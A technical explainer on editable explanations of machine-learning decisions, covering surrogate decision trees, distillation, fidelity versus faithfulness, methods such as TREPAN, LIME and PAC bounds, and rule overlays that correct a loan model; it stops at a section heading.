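# Editable explanations of machine-learning decisions and their fidelity to the model

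## What is an editable explanation of a model's decision?

An editable explanation is a representation of a machine-learning model's reasoning that a person can read and edit, with the aim of changing the model's later decisions. It is usually a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, but with language models it can also be a chain of written steps. The subject draws on explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for the outputs of systems too complicated to read directly, and interactive machine learning, which lets people correct a system while it learns.

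A *model*, in this sense, is a system that has learned from past cases how to turn a description of a new case into an output. Take a bank whose model approves or denies loans. The description consists of *features*, single facts about the applicant such as income, existing debt and postcode. A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes/no tests on the features, and each of its branches ends in a decision. Suppose the bank's screen shows this tree, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

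- Income at least 40? If not, deny.
- If so, debt at least 20? If so, deny; otherwise approve.

An applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 10 gets the loan, but would be refused with a debt of 25. An applicant with an income of 30 is refused whatever the debt. A loan officer can trace any case through the tree by hand and see which test to disagree with. If 20 seems too strict a limit on debt, the officer can change it to 30. How that edit affects the next applicant depends on whether the tree is the model itself or a separate explanation of it.

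### The model, an imitation, or a text

In the simplest case, the tree is the model. Such a model is a *glass box*, meaning that the user reads exactly what computes the decision. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the mathematics of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write this as E(f) = f, where f is the model and E(f) is its explanation. If the officer changes the debt limit from 20 to 30, the applicant with a debt of 25 gets the loan, because the program runs the test that the officer changed. The edit is certain to take effect, though the new limit may be unwise.

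Many banks would get better predictions from a neural network, which computes its decisions from thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. If a bank uses one, the tree on the screen is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network. Developers usually make a surrogate by *distillation*, which means collecting the network's decisions on many applicants and training a tree to reproduce them. Crossing out 20 in this tree changes only the tree. The network will still deny the applicant with a debt of 25 unless developers also add a rule that overrides its output, retrain it on data that reflect the edit, or replace it with a new network built from the edited tree.

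A tree can also be text written by a language model. When asked to decide on a loan and explain the decision, the model can write out the same two tests, word for word. It produces them as it produces any other sentence, and they may have little to do with the computation behind the decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. A user edits such a tree by changing the text and giving it back to the model as input. The model's next decision may follow the new wording or stay the same.

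All three trees can look identical. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation *introspective* if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a *post-hoc rationalisation* if it comes from another system or from observing the model's behaviour from outside. They consider it vital to know which kind an explanation is when the purpose is to correct faults, predict a critical system's behaviour or comply with the law, but the end user may have no way of telling. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a developer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives each word a weight. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast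 doubt on them. For a two-test tree the check is easy, because an engineer can look at the code the bank runs.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If the tree and the network reach the same decision on 93 of 100 applicants, the tree's fidelity on those applicants is 93%. For a tree T, a model M and inputs x₁ to xₙ,

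$$\text{fidelity}(T, M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,T(x_i) = M(x_i)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement. Subhash and colleagues give a more general version, which they trace to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1995: choose any measure of the gap between two outputs and average it over the inputs. If the measure counts 1 for every disagreement, that average is one minus the fidelity above.

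A fidelity score applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it, so a bank that opened a branch in a poorer district would have to measure fidelity again. Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares decisions with the right answers. If the network wrongly turns down a good borrower, a tree with perfect fidelity does too. Early researchers treated the two as separate measures. The survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) lists accuracy and fidelity as separate criteria for rules extracted from a network, along with consistency and comprehensibility.

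*Faithfulness* is whether the reasons in the explanation are the ones that determine the model's output. Suppose the network ignores debt and turns down applicants from certain postcodes, where nearly everyone in the bank's records owes 20 or more, while hardly anyone elsewhere does. The tree agrees with the network almost everywhere, but its second test is unfaithful because it uses debt. An officer who raises the limit to 30 is adjusting a test that the network never makes. More generally, Sheh and Monteath point out that many explanations, possibly infinitely many, will fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the underlying process.

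*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Debt is an ordinary reason for refusing a loan, so the officer would probably believe the tree in the postcode case too. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. Language models can easily produce such explanations because they write well. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticises research on language models' self-explanations for focusing too much on plausibility.

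Experiments have also shown that an explanation's plausibility and its match to the model do not always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used explanations to steer the training of models that could rely on a misleading shortcut in the data. Two training methods made the explanations more plausible but improved their match to the model less consistently. Another made the model more robust to changes in the shortcut but worsened the match. A reader's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it describes the model.

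The difference matters legally for lenders. US law requires a creditor who denies a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the rules as requiring those reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A letter that gave the applicant's debt as the reason in the postcode case would fail that standard, no matter how high the tree's fidelity was.

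The literature does not use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" consistently. Subhash and colleagues treat them as two names for one property, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, use both as synonyms for "correctness". *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* measures the match between explanation and decision process and calls it "fidelity". *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, first describes fidelity as the approximation of a model's predictions, then lists a metric called "faithfulness correlation" among the ways to measure it. In work on language models, "faithfulness" can also mean that an answer sticks to what the user supplied, a confusion that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to clear up.

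Part of the confusion comes from assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption beneath much of this research but did not endorse it. Anyone who accepts it can measure faithfulness by counting how often predictions agree. The postcode case shows how the assumption can fail. From here on, *fidelity* means only that outputs agree, and *faithfulness* means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision, whichever word a cited paper uses.

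### Reading, querying and editing

Most explanations are read-only. When a bank shows an officer a decision tree that explains a model's decision, for example, the officer can read the tree but not change it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes people in this position as "passive observers" with no control over the system.

A queryable explanation lets a user ask further questions about a decision without changing the model. In Sheh and Monteath's examples, a user might ask which other cases the system treats as similar, or how far one attribute would have to move before the decision changed. For the applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 25, the tree shows that any debt below 20 would change the decision. If the tree is a surrogate, this answer holds for the network only as far as the two agree near that point.

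An editable explanation lets the officer act on the answer. Teso and colleagues describe an early example, EluciDebug, which sorted email into categories such as work and personal. It showed the words the classifier relied on and how much each one counted, and let the user raise or lower those weights directly. Ordinary correction gives the user much less control. A user can tell a mail program that a colleague's message about baseball is personal, but can't choose which words the program learns from. EluciDebug's explanation was a glass box, meaning that it displayed the model's own parameters, so edits to it changed the model directly.

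EluciDebug's designers also drew up principles for such tools, including that users should be able to undo changes easily and that the system should always honour feedback. The second principle matters because people who see their corrections disappear may stop making them. A surrogate tree that accepts edits but passes none on to the network would break this principle while appearing to satisfy it.

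### Origins

The practice of extracting rules from neural networks is older than the phrase "explainable AI". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) dates it to the late 1980s. With KBANN, an early system, developers built a person's domain knowledge into a network, trained the network, and extracted updated rules from it. TREPAN, from the 1990s, grows a decision tree from a trained network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, reports that TREPAN's trees are comprehensible and keep a high fidelity to the network. The same review describes a rule-extraction method that replaces the original labels in the training data with the predictions of a group of networks, which is distillation as defined above. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* objects that the rules extracted by all the early methods only approximate the network.

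A different line of work began with databases. *Query by Browsing* (Dix and Patrick, 1994) describes a prototype for people who could not write database queries. The user scrolls through the records, ticks some they want and crosses out some they don't. A learning algorithm called ID3 then grows a decision tree that separates the ticked records from the crossed-out ones. The program displays the tree as a textual query and highlights every record the query selects. The user can accept the query, ignore it and continue marking records, reject it, or press a "Yes but ..." button to signal that it selects too many records or too few.

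Dix and Patrick showed the query as well as the highlighted records because the records alone do not determine the rule. Nobody can tell from a list of selected employees whether the salary limit is 15,000 or 15,500. They also worked through a bank example in which the user ticks two of six customers, the two who have exceeded their overdraft limit and are at least 100 pounds overdrawn. Both happen to be men with the title "Mr", and none of the other four has that title. The single test "title = Mr" separates the records perfectly, so ID3 would choose it. If that feature is forbidden, the algorithm tests whether the balance is below the overdraft limit and then whether it is above −100, which also separates the records perfectly. The two trees agree on all six customers but give different reasons, and the first tree's reason is discriminatory. The user could notice this because the tree was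 displayed, though the remedy in 1994 was to mark more examples.

Interactive machine learning developed around the same kind of loop. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Fails and Olsen (2003) proposed that people should repeatedly train a classifier, look at its output and correct it. To train a skin classifier in their tool, Crayons, a user paints a few patches of skin and background in camera images, sees how the classifier colours the whole picture, and paints again where it went wrong. They show a usable skin classifier after three rounds. However, the user sees only the results. Teso and colleagues observe that people working this way can reconstruct the model's logic only approximately, from changes in its behaviour, so they find it hard to anticipate which correction would help.

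A 2025 version of Query-by-Browsing lets users give their own reasons. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could explain their judgments to an AI system, reversing the usual direction of explanation, and Dix adapted the program to try this out. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (2025) describes the mechanism. A user can mark a whole column as important or as one to ignore. When the algorithm picks the next test, it leaves out ignored columns and multiplies the score of important ones by a fixed factor. A user can also mark a single cell, for example to show that the name "Tom" is irrelevant for that record. Such a mark has little effect near the top of the tree, where the record is one among many, and more effect lower down, where few records remain. Users can influence how the tree grows, but they do not write its tests, and the program cannot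 always follow their preferences.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, gave the idea its present name and let users write the tests themselves. They object that read-only explanations give people no way to correct a mistake they spot or to add knowledge the model lacks. Their tool, CoExplain, displays a neural network's decisions as a tree, drawn as a flowchart. It also turns a tree that the user writes into a network, and can then train that network further on data. After the training, it distils a new tree from the network, so the user is again reading a surrogate.

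## How is a decision tree extracted from a model, and how closely does it agree?

CoExplain distils its final tree from a trained network, and most other surrogates are made similarly. To distil a model, developers need only a supply of inputs and the ability to run the model on them, not access to its weights.

### Growing a tree from the model's decisions

Suppose a bank wants a decision tree that imitates its loan network. Its developers run the network on the records of 100 past applicants and save each decision. They ignore the true labels, which show who repaid, because the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too.

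Next the developers need a first test. A tree-growing program tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the test that best separates the network's approvals from its denials. A common yardstick is *information gain*, which rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If the network approves a share p of a group, the group's entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the network treats everyone in the group alike and 1 when it approves exactly half. The gain of a test is the entropy of the whole group S minus the average entropy of the two groups that the test creates, weighted by their size:

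$$\text{gain} = H(S)-\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n}H(S_{\text{yes}})-\frac{n_{\text{no}}}{n}H(S_{\text{no}})$$

Say the network approves 40 of the 100 applicants, which gives an entropy of 0.971. Sixty applicants have an income of at least 40, and the network approves 40 of them, so their entropy is 0.918. It denies all 40 applicants with lower incomes, so their entropy is 0. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.551, so the income test reduces the entropy by 0.971 − 0.551 = 0.420. Testing whether debt is at least 20 splits the applicants into a group of 30 and a group of 70. The network denies everyone in the first group and approves 40 in the second. This test reduces the entropy by only 0.281, so income goes at the top of the tree.

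The program then repeats the search inside each branch. The low-income branch needs no further test. Among the other 60 applicants, the debt test separates the 40 approvals from the 20 denials perfectly, so the tree is complete.

Real records rarely divide so cleanly, and a program can keep adding tests until each branch ends with only a handful of applicants. *Pruning* removes some of these tests. A common method starts at the bottom of the tree, replaces a test with a single decision, and keeps the shorter tree if its agreement with the network on a separate set of applicants does not fall. When a tree learns from true labels, pruning helps keep it from fitting errors in those labels. Labels from a network that always gives the same applicant the same answer contain no such errors, but a threshold based on six applicants can still be due to chance.

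Finally, the developers measure fidelity on applicants they did not use to grow or prune the tree. A score on the original 100 would overstate fidelity, because a large enough tree could have a separate branch for each of them.

### TREPAN and the use of extra queries

Each test in a decision tree divides the cases, so the lower tests are based on fewer of them. After five even two-way splits, 1,000 records leave about 31 at each node. Someone learning from repayment records can't get more borrowers' histories on demand, but a trained network will classify any applicant the developers invent. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a method built around this difference.

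Before TREPAN chooses a test at a point in the tree, it collects the tests on the path above as constraints, for example an income of at least 40 and a debt of at least 20. It then invents an applicant by drawing random values for all the features within those constraints, and has the network classify the result. According to *X-TREPAN* (2015), it makes enough of these queries to bring the number of cases at that point up to a fixed minimum. Craven and Shavlik set the minimum at 1,000, so a point that 31 real records reach would get 969 invented ones.

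TREPAN invents applicants by modelling how often each value occurs in the training data, separately for each feature. It can therefore produce implausible combinations, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. The training data may include no one like that, so the network's decision could be arbitrary, and the tree may use tests to describe it.

TREPAN also changes the order in which a tree grows. Instead of finishing one branch before starting another, it expands the point n with the highest value of

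$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at n, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those cases. A point that 30% of cases reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.03. One that 5% reach, with 60% agreement, scores 0.02 and has to wait. If the developers stop early, they have already made the most valuable improvements. Growth ends at a point when TREPAN is confident that the network gives nearly every case there the same decision, and ends altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

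TREPAN can use *m-of-n* tests as well as single thresholds. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and passes any case that meets at least m, such as two out of "income at least 40", "debt below 20" and "three years in the same job". These tests keep trees short but make them awkward to edit. If an officer relaxes the debt limit, the change affects only applicants who meet exactly one of the other two conditions. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), m-of-n tests also make TREPAN harder to use on problems with many features, and several later methods went back to ordinary tests. One of them kept TREPAN's sampling and grew a standard tree from the sampled points.

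Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard tree-growing program that learned from the true labels. All figures are percentages on held-out cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
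| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They also had fewer tests, especially on protein-coding DNA, where they averaged 10 and C4.5's averaged 155. Learning from a good model's decisions can therefore produce a smaller, more accurate tree than learning directly from the training data. However, the networks TREPAN learned from were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

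Fidelity figures are hard to interpret because two classifiers that are both usually right must usually agree, even if they are unrelated. On protein-coding DNA, the network was right 94.1% of the time and C4.5 90.3%, so the two must have agreed on at least 84.4% of cases, although C4.5 never saw the network's output. TREPAN's 92.4% fidelity should therefore be compared with 84.4% rather than with zero. On the promoters, TREPAN's tree matched the true answers (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). Agreement on the cases the network gets wrong is also useful to measure, because being good at the task does not help a tree reproduce the network's mistakes.

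Another way to extract rules is to read them from the network's weights. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for networks in which each unit computes a linear function within any one region of the inputs, as is true of many common networks. The method works out the regions for the first layer, combines them layer by layer, and ends with a list of rules. For a toy network that judges tomatoes by colour and size, it produces the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. The rules give the same prediction as the network on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% by construction. However, the inputs must all be categories, so incomes and debts have to be divided into ranges beforehand, and combining the rules of many units can produce an enormous number of candidates. Lal and Mithal describe such methods as higher in fidelity but harder to understand than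 methods that only query the network.

### Why 95% fidelity can mean nothing

Because fidelity counts every agreement equally, a tree can have high fidelity even if it never reproduces a rare decision. Suppose a more lenient network denies 50 of 1,000 applicants. A "tree" with no tests, which approves everyone, agrees with the network on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%. But it reproduces none of the denials, so an officer could not use it to see why the network denies applicants.

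By comparison, a tree that makes some real tests might deny 100 applicants, including 40 of the 50 whom the network denies.

| | Tree that approves everyone | Tree with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 93% |
| Network's 50 denials reproduced | 0 (0%) | 40 (80%) |
| Network's 950 approvals reproduced | 950 (100%) | 890 (93.7%) |
| Tree's denials that the network shares | none made | 40 of 100 |

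Anyone who chose by overall fidelity would pick the empty tree. Reporting agreement separately for each type of decision avoids this problem. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) does so by giving a true-positive and a true-negative rate for its surrogates. The last row of the table shows that the network denies only 40% of the applicants whom the second tree denies, so the tree is a poor guide to any particular denial, even though it finds most of the network's denials.

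When the model's output is a number, such as an estimated risk of default, exact agreement is too much to ask. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, point to R-squared as a way to test fidelity that is in wide use for such models:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \bigl(M(x_i)-T(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(M(x_i)-\bar{M}\bigr)^2}$$

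Here M̄ is the model's average output. If the model gives four applicants risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and a one-test tree gives 0.15 to the first two and 0.45 to the others, the squared errors sum to 0.05. The squared distances from the model's average of 0.3 sum to 0.14, so R-squared is 1 − 0.05/0.14, or about 0.64. Unlike percentage agreement, R-squared has a built-in baseline, because a tree that gives everyone the average scores 0 and a worse tree scores below 0.

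Other numerical scores do not. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) divide each error by the larger of the two outputs, average the results and subtract the average from 1. On the four applicants above, the one-test tree scores 0.71 by this measure, but the tree that gives everyone 0.3 scores 0.63. A reader who saw only the 0.63 might think that tree matched most of the model's behaviour.

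A second measure to report is *coverage*, the share of cases that an explanation applies to. A full tree covers every case, but a set of rules can miss some. A rule that denies anyone with a debt above 90 might match the network perfectly but apply to only eight applicants in a thousand. Yuan and colleagues therefore measure both a rule's fidelity on the cases that meet its conditions and the proportion of the data that those cases make up. In their experiments, coverage dropped sharply on all ten data sets as the minimum fidelity for each rule approached 90%. A developer can thus raise the fidelity of a rule set by leaving out the difficult cases.

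Third, a fidelity score depends on where the test cases came from. TREPAN's published scores measure agreement on real held-out records, though the tree learned partly from artificial ones. Other tools measure fidelity only on artificial variations of a single case, or on the data used to train the surrogate. These scores measure different things, so a percentage needs a description of the sample beside it.

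### The price of a closer match

A larger tree can nearly always imitate a model more closely. Suppose a network denies everyone whose debt is more than half their income. On a chart of debt against income, that boundary is a sloping line. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with one threshold, which draws a horizontal or vertical line. The tree therefore has to approximate the slope with a staircase, and each extra step improves the match but gives the reader another test to follow. In a two-feature example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, a tree with seven leaves agreed with the model on 92% of a grid of points, and closer agreement required a larger tree.

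Human attention limits how far this can go. Yuan and colleagues tried to keep individual rules short by drawing them from a hundred trees instead of one. They required every rule to match the model on at least 85% of the cases it covered, then compared these rules with those from a single surrogate tree. On most of the two-class problems, their rules covered nearly all the data with only two conditions each, while the single tree needed much longer rules to do the same. Their method produced more rules, though about 15 were enough on every data set but one. A designer can therefore choose between a few long rules and more short ones. Short rules have an advantage for editing because changing one does not alter a whole branch below it.

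Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) built the surrogate in *DeforestVis* from *decision stumps*, trees with a single test, which vote on the outcome. They note that people who used Yuan and colleagues' tool almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. An algorithm called AdaBoost adds the stumps one at a time. After each stump, it gives more weight to the cases that the stump got wrong, so those cases have more influence on the next one. A stump's vote has a weight of log((1 − err)/err), where err is its error rate. With natural logarithms, a stump that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is wrong half the time gets 0.

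DeforestVis builds 50 such surrogates with increasing numbers of stumps and plots fidelity against the number of stumps, so the user can choose how many to use. On a breast-cancer data set with 699 cases, three stumps reproduced over 97% of the model's predictions and 11 reproduced all of them. Fidelity was lower on a diabetes data set with 768 cases, where eight stumps reproduced over 90% of the predictions and the best surrogate, with many more stumps, reproduced about 96%.

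These results are probably close to the best that stumps can do, because Chatzimparmpas and colleagues measured fidelity on the training cases and used a model that is easy for stumps to imitate. That model, an "explainable boosting machine", mostly adds up separate contributions from single features. A vote of stumps does the same, so it cannot express a rule such as "debt matters only when income is low". The researchers chose this model because it led to fewer rules than the alternatives they tried.

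DeforestVis also lets the user change a stump's threshold. In the breast-cancer example, a stump classifies a tumour as benign if a measure of cell shape is below 0.15. The display shows that most cases between 0.2 and 0.25 are also benign, so the user moves the threshold to 0.25 and watches which cases change sides. The user bases this edit on the true diagnoses, so it can make the surrogate more accurate but less faithful to the model's outputs. The edit doesn't change the original model, and in a second example the imagined analyst intends to discard that model and use the corrected stumps instead.

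### Explaining one region at a time

To explain a single decision, a developer can use a surrogate that matches the model only on similar cases. The developer generates inputs near that case, collects the model's outputs, optionally gives closer inputs more weight, and fits a simple model. LIME, the best-known tool of this kind, fits a linear formula, but the simple model can also be a tree. A complicated decision boundary is often simpler near a single case, so a local surrogate can be smaller than one that covers all inputs, more faithful to the model's outputs, or both.

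The user loses coverage, and the explanation can depend heavily on how wide the region is. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a two-feature problem and fitted linear surrogates to explain its decision at one point, sampling 2,000 inputs from circles of different sizes around it. One feature counted in favour of the outcome with the widest circle but against it with narrower ones. They therefore recommend looking at a range of widths rather than a single setting, which seems sensible for any tool whose explanations people are meant to act on.

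Fidelity changes with the width too. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured the typical gap between the surrogate's and the model's predicted probabilities, where the largest possible gap is 1. For one model of a wine data set, LIME's error was 0.009 in the narrowest region they tried and 0.848 in the widest. Their method, which fits lines with bends, had errors of 0.003 and 0.226 in the same regions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that trees are worse at following curved relationships, but they compared their method with two linear ones, so their experiments do not show how a tree would have done.

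*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses a decision tree to explain how a model classifies an image, and can guarantee the tree's fidelity to the model under certain conditions. It divides the image into d segments, each of which can be visible or covered, so there are 2^d versions of the image. It runs the model on a sample of these versions and grows a tree that splits on whether a given segment is visible. Each leaf gives probabilities for several classes at once, such as "tennis ball" and two breeds of dog.

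To provide this guarantee, LIMEtree takes the version of the image that reaches each leaf with the fewest covered segments, runs the model on it, and replaces the leaf's probabilities with the model's own. The tree then matches the model exactly on one version per leaf. One of Sokol and Flach's examples has eight segments, hence 256 versions, and a tree with four leaves is certain to match the model on only four of them. To be certain of matching on every version, the tree needs a leaf for each, which means up to 2^d leaves for d segments, or 256 for eight segments and more than a million for 20. A tree of that size is a complete table of the model's answers, and Sokol and Flach liken it to extreme overfitting. A program can still search it for the smallest change to the image that switches the model's prediction from tennis ball to golden retriever, without showing the user the whole tree.

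Even then, the guarantee applies only to versions of one image with segments covered in one way. When Sokol and Flach covered all but one segment of a dog photograph, filling each with its own average colour, the model gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. When they used black, it gave 9%. Two surrogates, one for each way of covering segments, can both match the model perfectly and still lead to different conclusions about which segments matter.

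The guarantee is hard to extend to the tables of numbers that banks use. To turn income into a yes/no feature, a tool must divide it into ranges, and a range such as "income between 40 and 60" does not determine which income to give the model. The network might approve an applicant with an income of 58 and deny one with an income of 42. Categories such as type of employment do not cause this problem, because each yes/no pattern corresponds to one actual value.

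### How many queries are enough?

For larger sets of inputs, statistics can replace the exhaustive table. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, ask how many queries it takes before agreement on the sample becomes good evidence of agreement in general. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*. "Approximately" means that tree and model disagree on at most a share ε of cases, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the tree comes from a finite collection of |H| possible trees and disagrees with the model on at most k of m sampled cases. The guarantee then holds if m is at least k/ε and

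$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\epsilon^{\,1-k}}{\delta}\right)+k\right]+k$$

A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all cases is unlikely to show only k disagreements in a large random sample. There are at most |H| such trees, so the chance that any of them does so is at most |H| times the chance for one. The bound gives the sample size at which this total falls below δ. Because |H| appears inside a logarithm, allowing far more possible trees increases the number of queries only moderately.

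Ozaki and colleagues applied the bound to gender bias in four language models of the BERT family, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Each sentence had a blank followed by "was born", a time period, a place and an occupation. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the model filled the blank with "he" or "she". They set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, which guarantees fidelity of at least 80% with at least 90% probability. For trees with three tests and no disagreements on the sample, they counted 3²² possible trees, with one factor of 3 for each of the 22 yes/no features, and the formula gives a sample size of 124 sentences. For trees with 18 tests and up to 15 disagreements, it gives 546.

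The bound does not ensure that a suitable tree exists. Ozaki and colleagues needed trees with 18 tests to avoid any disagreement on the sample, but ten tests were enough if they allowed five disagreements. The trees relied mainly on occupation. Of the rules the researchers found most often, half predicted "she" from "nurse", and most of the rest predicted "he" from "industrialist", "footballer" or "boxer". This agrees with an earlier study of the same models that used another method. These results do not establish whether such rules can serve as an editable account of a language model.

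The researchers hardly needed the bound here. Six of their 16 sample sizes are larger than 360, the total number of sentences, so running every sentence through the model once would have taken less computation and given the tree's exact fidelity. The formula is more useful when the inputs can't all be listed, though it then applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. The theorem doesn't cover TREPAN's practice of inventing cases for particular branches, because that changes the source of the cases while the tree is growing. Ozaki and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

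The base-rate problem also remains. A guarantee of 80% fidelity would be worthless for the network that denies 50 applicants in 1,000, since a tree that approves everyone already agrees with it 95% of the time. With the same collection of three-test trees and no disagreements on the sample, lowering ε to 0.01 takes about 2,200 queries, which a computer can run quickly. But a tree with 99% fidelity may still differ from the network on ten applicants in 1,000. If the network denies all ten, the tree misses a fifth of the denials. To rule that out, the bank would have to draw a separate sample of applicants the network denies and apply the bound to them alone.

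## How can an edit change a model's decisions without rebuilding the model?

When a loan officer raises the debt limit in a surrogate tree from 20 to 30, the network's decisions stay the same until developers carry the edit over. They can leave the network as it is and correct its inputs or outputs, which works immediately. They can also use the edit to train the network, which changes the network itself but with weaker guarantees.

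### Rules layered over the model

In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) built an overlay for organisations whose policies change faster than their data. In their example, a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The lender then lowers the age limit to 26. Its model was trained on decisions made under the old policy, so it may keep rejecting people between the two limits.

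The overlay works with a surrogate made of if-then rules. When a user edits a rule, the overlay stores the old version, the new version and a *transformation*, which is an instruction for altering a case. It then handles a 28-year-old applicant who meets the other two conditions as follows:

1. The model decides the case, and the overlay looks for stored edits that apply to it.
2. The overlay compares the applicant with both versions of the rule. A 28-year-old satisfies only the new version, so the decision should be approval.
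3. If the model has already approved the loan, the overlay does nothing more.
4. If the model has refused it, the overlay changes the applicant's age to just past the old limit, 31 by default, and runs the model again.

On the second run, the model still uses everything else in the application. If it now approves the loan, age was the obstacle. If it refuses again, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the applicant's repayment history, and the refusal stands. Daly and colleagues call this a *soft constraint*. A lender that must comply with a regulation can instead choose a *hard constraint*, in which the overlay applies the edited rule's decision whatever the second run's result.

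A soft constraint works only if the surrogate's rule reflects what the model actually bases its decision on. In the postcode case, the network doesn't use debt, so the overlay would resubmit the application with a debt of 19 and get the same refusal, and the officer's edit would have no effect. A hard constraint would approve the loan, but it would also approve everyone else the edited rule covers, including people the network refused for good reason.

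Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four data sets with simulated users, whose corrections came from rules learned from all the data. Between retrainings, the soft overlay was more accurate than the model alone. It was also usually more accurate than the hard overlay, though not on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the right answer. In a harder test, the model learned from only 2% of the data and was never retrained. The soft overlay soon fell behind a competing model retrained after every ten newly labelled cases, while the hard overlay overtook that model. A soft overlay therefore suits small changes to a model that is already nearly right. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulated users' rules came partly from the test cases.

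### A tree that corrects the model's scores

Developers can also learn the corrections from new data and present them as a decision tree. In *Explainable and Local Correction of Classification Models Using Decision Trees* (2022), Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues consider a company that has an old model and some newly labelled cases but no longer has the original training data. The company wants to change as little as possible and to tell users exactly what has changed, as software release notes do.

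Their method adds a decision tree whose leaves contain corrections. A classifier usually gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. If the old model gives class k the score s_k(x) for a case x, and the tree's correction is T_k(x), the combined system chooses the class with the highest total, s_k(x) + T_k(x). In one illustration, the tree adds 0.2 to a score for people under 20, subtracts 0.3 for people in their thirties and leaves everyone else's score alone. To build the tree, the algorithm minimises

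$$g(T)=\sum_i\Bigl[-\log p_i+\lambda\,\lVert T(x_i)\rVert\Bigr]$$

where p_i is the probability that the corrected system gives to the right class for case i. The second term charges for the size of each correction, and a larger λ makes more of the corrections exactly zero.

On a set of skin-lesion images with clinical notes, the tree changed about 15% of the old model's predictions, while each of the other methods changed more than 25%. The tree also had the best ratio of good changes to bad ones. On census data, however, a random forest that used the old model's scores as an input changed fewer predictions than the tree.

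A correcting tree comes from labelled cases, so it is not itself a user's edit. But a developer can read the tree and trim a branch, which restores the old model's decisions for the cases that branch covers. In a follow-up, *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023), Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues mine separate correction rules to give developers more control over which predictions change.

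### Rectification

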